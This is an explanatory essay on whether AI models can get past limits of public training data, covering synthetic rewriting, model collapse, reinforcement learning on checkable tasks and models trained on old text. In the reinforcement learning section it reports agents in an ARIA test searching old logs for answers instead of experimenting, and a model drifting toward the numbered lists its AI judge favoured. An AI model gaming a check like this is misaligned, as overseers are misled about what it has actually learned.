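Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited computation would cut the data needed by a factor of five. Even that would only reduce a 75,000-fold gap to 15,000-fold. Closing the gap would take about seven improvements of that size, if their benefits multiplied in full. Methods that save data often overlap, so the real number would probably be higher.

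Some savings on single tests are larger. In Bazin and colleagues' review, a model called ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% after training on 100 million, so ELC-BERT's better design more than made up for having a tenth of the text. But BLiMP tests grammar, the skill in which small models already come closest to people, and ELC-BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, which makes the scores harder to compare. Nobody has shown a saving that large for the knowledge and judgement an accountant needs.

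Existing data could be enough for more subjects even if models still learned less efficiently than people. If a model now needs the equivalent of 8,000 books to become competent in a specialised subject, a method 100 times as data-efficient would need only 80, and many more professions have that much published material about their work.

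## Whether models can make the missing data themselves

Developers can use existing models to turn public data into more training data, without waiting for a learner as efficient as a person. The leading companies already do this on a large scale. Tramel, who works on synthetic data at Nvidia, calls such data "a multiplier on real data, not a replacement for it (yet)". On this view, public text and video only have to provide enough raw material. Some of the new data restates what people have written, and some records models' own attempts at tasks, graded by a program, a person or another model.

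### Rewriting documents

The simplest method is to have a model restate a document. Tramel's example starts with a source stating that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The model rewords this but keeps the state, year, amount and share the same. A model trained on both versions is less likely to memorise one particular wording.

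Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi K2, applied this to the factual part of its training text. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) and *Kimi K2* describe the main steps:

1. Moonshot wrote prompts that ask a model to restate a text in various styles and from various perspectives.
2. The model rewrote long documents one segment at a time, with the previous rewritten segment in view so that the whole stayed coherent.
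3. Moonshot joined the segments and checked that the result still meant the same as the original.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a model trained repeatedly on the original text answered 23.8% correctly, while one trained on ten rewritten versions instead answered 28.9% correctly. This test measures only the recall of facts. Moonshot was more cautious in the real training run and rewrote each text at most twice.

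Rewriting could help most with rare facts. If a fact appears only 15 times in a training set, a developer can't find more pages that mention it, but a model can restate the existing ones hundreds of times. Tramel cites work by Lin and colleagues (2025), who had a model turn documents into timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this material matched the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at recalling rare facts.

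Rewriting also loses information. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web documents as encyclopedia articles. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the new versions 708, so the rewriting probably removed some detail along with the padding. That is one reason to keep the originals in the training mixture.

### How much rewriting gains

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained only on web text. The best share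 of rewritten text was about 30%.

The 5- to 10-fold figure probably overstates what a leading company would gain, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text. They describe one of their rewriting styles as similar to aggressive filtering, so a company that already filters its data well has less to clean up. The comparison also used fresh web text, so it doesn't show how rewriting compares with repetition once fresh text has run out.

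*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Its method trains a model to write new documents related to existing ones, without help from a stronger model, so everything in the new text comes from the original collection. A mixture of real and generated text again did best. In training runs of about a trillion tokens reported in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best amount of generated text was about 125 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters and 250 billion for one with 6 billion. The larger model might have benefited from more, since 250 billion was the largest amount tested.

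These results seem to conflict, because Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated generated text slightly less well. The likely explanation is that generated text replaced fresh web text in their experiments, while in the bootstrapping experiments the alternative was to repeat real text, which loses value sooner for larger models. If so, the bootstrapping result is the better guide for a company that has run out of fresh web text.

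Cost is not much of an obstacle. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter model running on Nvidia's H100 chips can rewrite a billion tokens for $14 to $35. At that price, ten versions of the 80 trillion or so distinct, usable tokens on the web would cost $11 million to $28 million, which is very little compared with a $140 billion training system. Small models seem good enough, since Kang and colleagues got no consistent benefit from models larger than about 8 billion parameters.

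Variety is harder to get. According to Tramel, models stop improving sooner when all the rewritten text follows one format. So 800 trillion rewritten tokens would help a model far less than 800 trillion tokens of new human writing. Nobody has published a test near that scale, and the largest collections Tramel lists contain trillions of generated tokens.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. Tramel cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who studied successive generations of models, each trained on text written by the one before. The models gradually lost the rare parts of the original data, and their output became more uniform.

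Rare material disappears first because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any later generation.

The usual reply is that developers keep the human text and add generated text to it. Tramel cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for the finding that mixing in real data prevents collapse. In the example, the original documents still contain the fact however many new ones the developer adds, but the fact can become rarer. If the model writes 9,000 documents that all leave it out, its frequency falls from one in 1,000 documents to one in 10,000.

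Later evidence suggests that the type of generated text matters a lot. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten web pages, but they did see the patterns that theories of collapse predict when the training mixture included textbook chapters a model had written from keywords. When these chapters made up a third of the training text, models did better than on web text alone once they had trained on about 20 billion tokens, but they did worse when the share was two thirds.

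Microsoft's Phi models illustrate the same difficulty. Tramel says that about 40% of the training data for Phi-4 (2024) was synthetic, and that the series moved from artificial textbooks back towards mixing in web text. A developer who generates textbooks has to think of every topic in advance, but the web already covers millions of topics that no developer would think to list.

Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of generated text. Companies now go beyond that, since the models that write their training data were often trained on earlier models' output. Their newest models are still much better than the old ones, so collapse is not inevitable in practice. But these companies also keep adding human data, so their success is not evidence that a closed loop, with no new human data, would work.

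### Whether a model can add information

Even if collapse is avoidable, a model's writing can't contain information that the model doesn't have. Information theory makes this precise. Let W be the facts about the world, D the public data, and S the text that a model trained only on D writes. Since S depends on W only through D,

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; D) measures how much D reveals about W. Generated text can't reveal more about the world than the public data did. If nobody has published how a provincial tax office applies some rule, no amount of rewriting will fill the gap.

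But this inequality doesn't account for the computation that makes generated data useful. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but a reader has to calculate them. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, but AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games to find good ones. Similarly, one published paper may show that a drug blocks an enzyme and another that the enzyme drives a disease, without anyone having connected the two findings.

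The clearest real example is in mathematics. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Zhang (2026) describes how, in May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a real conceptual advance, although the system combined ideas from the existing mathematical literature. The answer was implicit in published work, but finding it took computation.

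Outside checks can also give a model information it didn't have. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a proof and exactly one is right, learning which one provides about 10 bits. Strictly speaking, a proof checker only does more computation, because the result already follows from the axioms. The same is true of running a program on an isolated computer. But the result of an experiment can depend on facts that nobody has recorded. The inequality then no longer applies, because S also depends on the world through the experiment.

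Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models lack a kind of reasoning that major discoveries need. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Induction** finds a general rule in many examples.
- **Deduction** works out what follows from given premises.
- **Abduction** proposes a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. Einstein had too little data to find the theory by induction, and he couldn't deduce its premises because deduction has to start from premises. Zahavy accepts that a model given those premises could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but he calls language models "structurally incapable" of inventing them. His position paper is built around this one historical case, which is limited support for such a strong claim.

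Even if Zahavy is right, his argument is mostly about the learner rather than the data. Einstein's colleagues could read the same physics he did, so the public record of the time was enough for him, given a human brain and ordinary experience of the world. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems models of the physical world learned from several senses, which is close to LeCun's position.

A new idea is also hard to teach to a model. Forethought points out that today's systems learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs rather than from the original paper alone. If an AI system invented something equally important, a few write-ups wouldn't be enough to teach it to the next model. The system would have to generate a large and varied body of text that shows the idea in use. Forethought thinks this is possible but would take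 substantial resources, and expects it to slow progress.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning is the main way developers combine computation with outside checks. The best-known published method, GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, works roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a task whose result a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.
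2. The model makes a group of attempts, each with its reasoning written out.
3. The program gives each attempt a score r, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average r̄ and divides by the group's standard deviation s, which gives A = (r − r̄)/s.
5. It then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

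If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in a group of eight. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally.

For this reason, what a model learns in pretraining affects how much it can gain from later training. Tramel cites Akter and colleagues (2025), who pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them from worked reasoning in mathematics, science and programming. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 32.4% on a programming test, compared with 13.2% for a model that had the same kind of reinforcement learning but was pretrained without the reasoning data.

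The check also has to be hard to bypass. In a test by the UK research agency ARIA (2026), AI agents had to discover the rules of a simulated world by experiment. In early runs, agents that could see logs from previous attempts sometimes searched them for the rules. Rewarding such runs would teach the model to search for logs rather than do experiments.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what the base model could already do. Much of the argument rests on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

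1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure in the experiment Nesov cites and found that base models overtook the trained ones once k was large enough.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 5% chance of solving each. Training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. By 14 attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 100 it will almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model can never solve more than one. Training made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

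Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns already present from pretraining. Tramel cites this finding and concludes that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Yue and colleagues' training runs were short, and there are two other reasons not to read too much into such results:

- **Lucky guesses.** If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 33% chance of getting it right at least once in 400 attempts. Guessing can therefore make a base model look as if it can solve a problem that it can't. This matters much less for proofs or for programs that have to pass many tests.
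- **Proofs.** DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained partly with reinforcement learning, solved 86.6% of a set of mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. So the training had not left it with only a few ways to tackle a problem. Without the base model's results on the same problems, however, this can't show that the training added abilities.

On long tasks, it also becomes hard in practice to distinguish reliability from ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 tries, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 37% of the time. Someone who gave both models a week's accounting work would conclude that only the second could do it, although they differ only in reliability.

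Developers can also repeat the process. Suppose reinforcement learning enables a model to solve problems in one attempt that its base model needed a hundred attempts to solve. The developer can add the solutions to the pretraining data for a new base model, which may then solve harder problems within a hundred attempts. AlphaZero improved through a similar cycle, but the rules of Go determine the winner of every game. It isn't clear how long this would work for language models, even in mathematics.

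### Tasks without an automatic check

A program can check whether a set of accounts balances, but it can't easily check whether the accountant was right to distrust a client's sales figures. Sometimes later events show whether a judgment was right, but a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract clause holds up in court, and any one ruling may depend mostly on the judge.

Developers can have another model do the marking instead, often with a list of criteria. For example, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well their model followed instructions. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training, but an earlier version of the model came out of this training responding in numbered lists, presumably because the judge rated them highly.

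A judge of this kind can train a model to give more helpful or better organised answers, since a model trained on enough text can recognise those qualities. It is less reliable on questions where professionals disagree, or where the right answer depends on unpublished knowledge. If the judge can't tell a sound valuation from one that is only plausible, the training will reward both equally.

The other hope is that practice on mathematics and programming improves reasoning in general. Some of what models learn this way surely carries over, since checking one's steps helps in law as well as in algebra. But in September 2026 Forethought still judged generalisation from reinforcement learning to be fairly limited. AI companies' spending suggests the same, since they would have little reason to pay former investment bankers to demonstrate financial modelling if training on mathematics and code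 produced that skill by itself.

### Models trained only on old text

To test directly whether models can go beyond their training data, researchers have recently begun to train them only on text from before a certain year and then test them on later discoveries. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested a cut-off of 1911, to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Simply telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after the cut-off does not reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

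The results so far are mostly failures. According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, along with the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually produced plausible-sounding physics that led to no useful result.

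Talkie, a larger model by Levine and colleagues, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on text this old could write Python, a language invented decades later, after seeing a few examples. With 100 attempts per problem, the models did far worse than ones trained on the modern web, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

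Later facts can easily slip into the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Predictions get worse around each model's cut-off date, as they should, but particular facts could still have leaked, so an apparent discovery would need careful checking.

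The failures are weak evidence about the largest models. Training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of what the original GPT-4 took, and nobody would expect a modern model trained with so little computation to invent relativity either. Scanning errors also fill old text with garbled words. In the team's experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

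Levine and colleagues also trained an identical model on modern web text for comparison. The modern model scored higher on general knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. A larger version of this comparison would be more informative, and the team estimates that it can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. That would probably still be a small fraction of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on, so nobody can run Hassabis's test at the scale of today's best models with current methods.

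### What developers add from outside

The leading companies use other data alongside generated data. OpenAI and Anthropic list private datasets and users' conversations among their sources. Forethought says that data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from crowds of ordinary workers to qualified experts, who write demonstrations and design tasks. The company Mechanize builds reinforcement learning tasks from real software systems. *Kimi K2* describes reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments.

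Whether such a system would show that existing public data is enough depends on where the additional knowledge comes from:

| What the developer adds | Source of the new content | Is public data still enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten public documents | Public text | Yes, if the rewriting model learned only from public data |
| Public mathematics problems and a proof checker | Computation | Yes |
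| Tasks built from open-source software | Public code and engineers' design work | Mostly |
| Grades from another model | The grader's training data | Only if the grader learned from public data |
| Books that anyone can buy | Published text | Yes, on a broad meaning of "public" |
| Results of new experiments | The world | No |
| Private archives and users' conversations | Unpublished text | No |
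| Demonstrations by paid experts | What the experts know | No |

The hardest cases are when people design the tasks or write the marking criteria. A marking scheme that ten experienced litigators wrote for a model's legal briefs brings in their expertise, even if it is only a page long, whereas a proof checker contains no legal knowledge. Engineers who turn open-source software into tasks are somewhere in between, because the software was already public but they contribute some judgement about what is worth practising.

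How much expert demonstrations matter depends on what they teach. The bankers' examples may mainly show a model how to set out its work, as the examples in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments seem to have done, in which case the model learned most of the skill from public data. But if they teach it when to distrust a sales figure, they are an essential part of its training. A company could test this by leaving out the demonstrations and marking schemes for one occupation and measuring how far the model's performance in that occupation falls. No company seems to have published such a test.

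Forethought expects paid experts to become less useful as models approach their level, because experts can't demonstrate what they can't do. Developers would then need harder tasks with checkable results, or models that think for a long time to write better demonstrations than any person could. Forethought expects data to be harder to improve at that stage, but this is a problem for systems that go beyond the best people, since a system that only has to match a good accountant can still learn from one.
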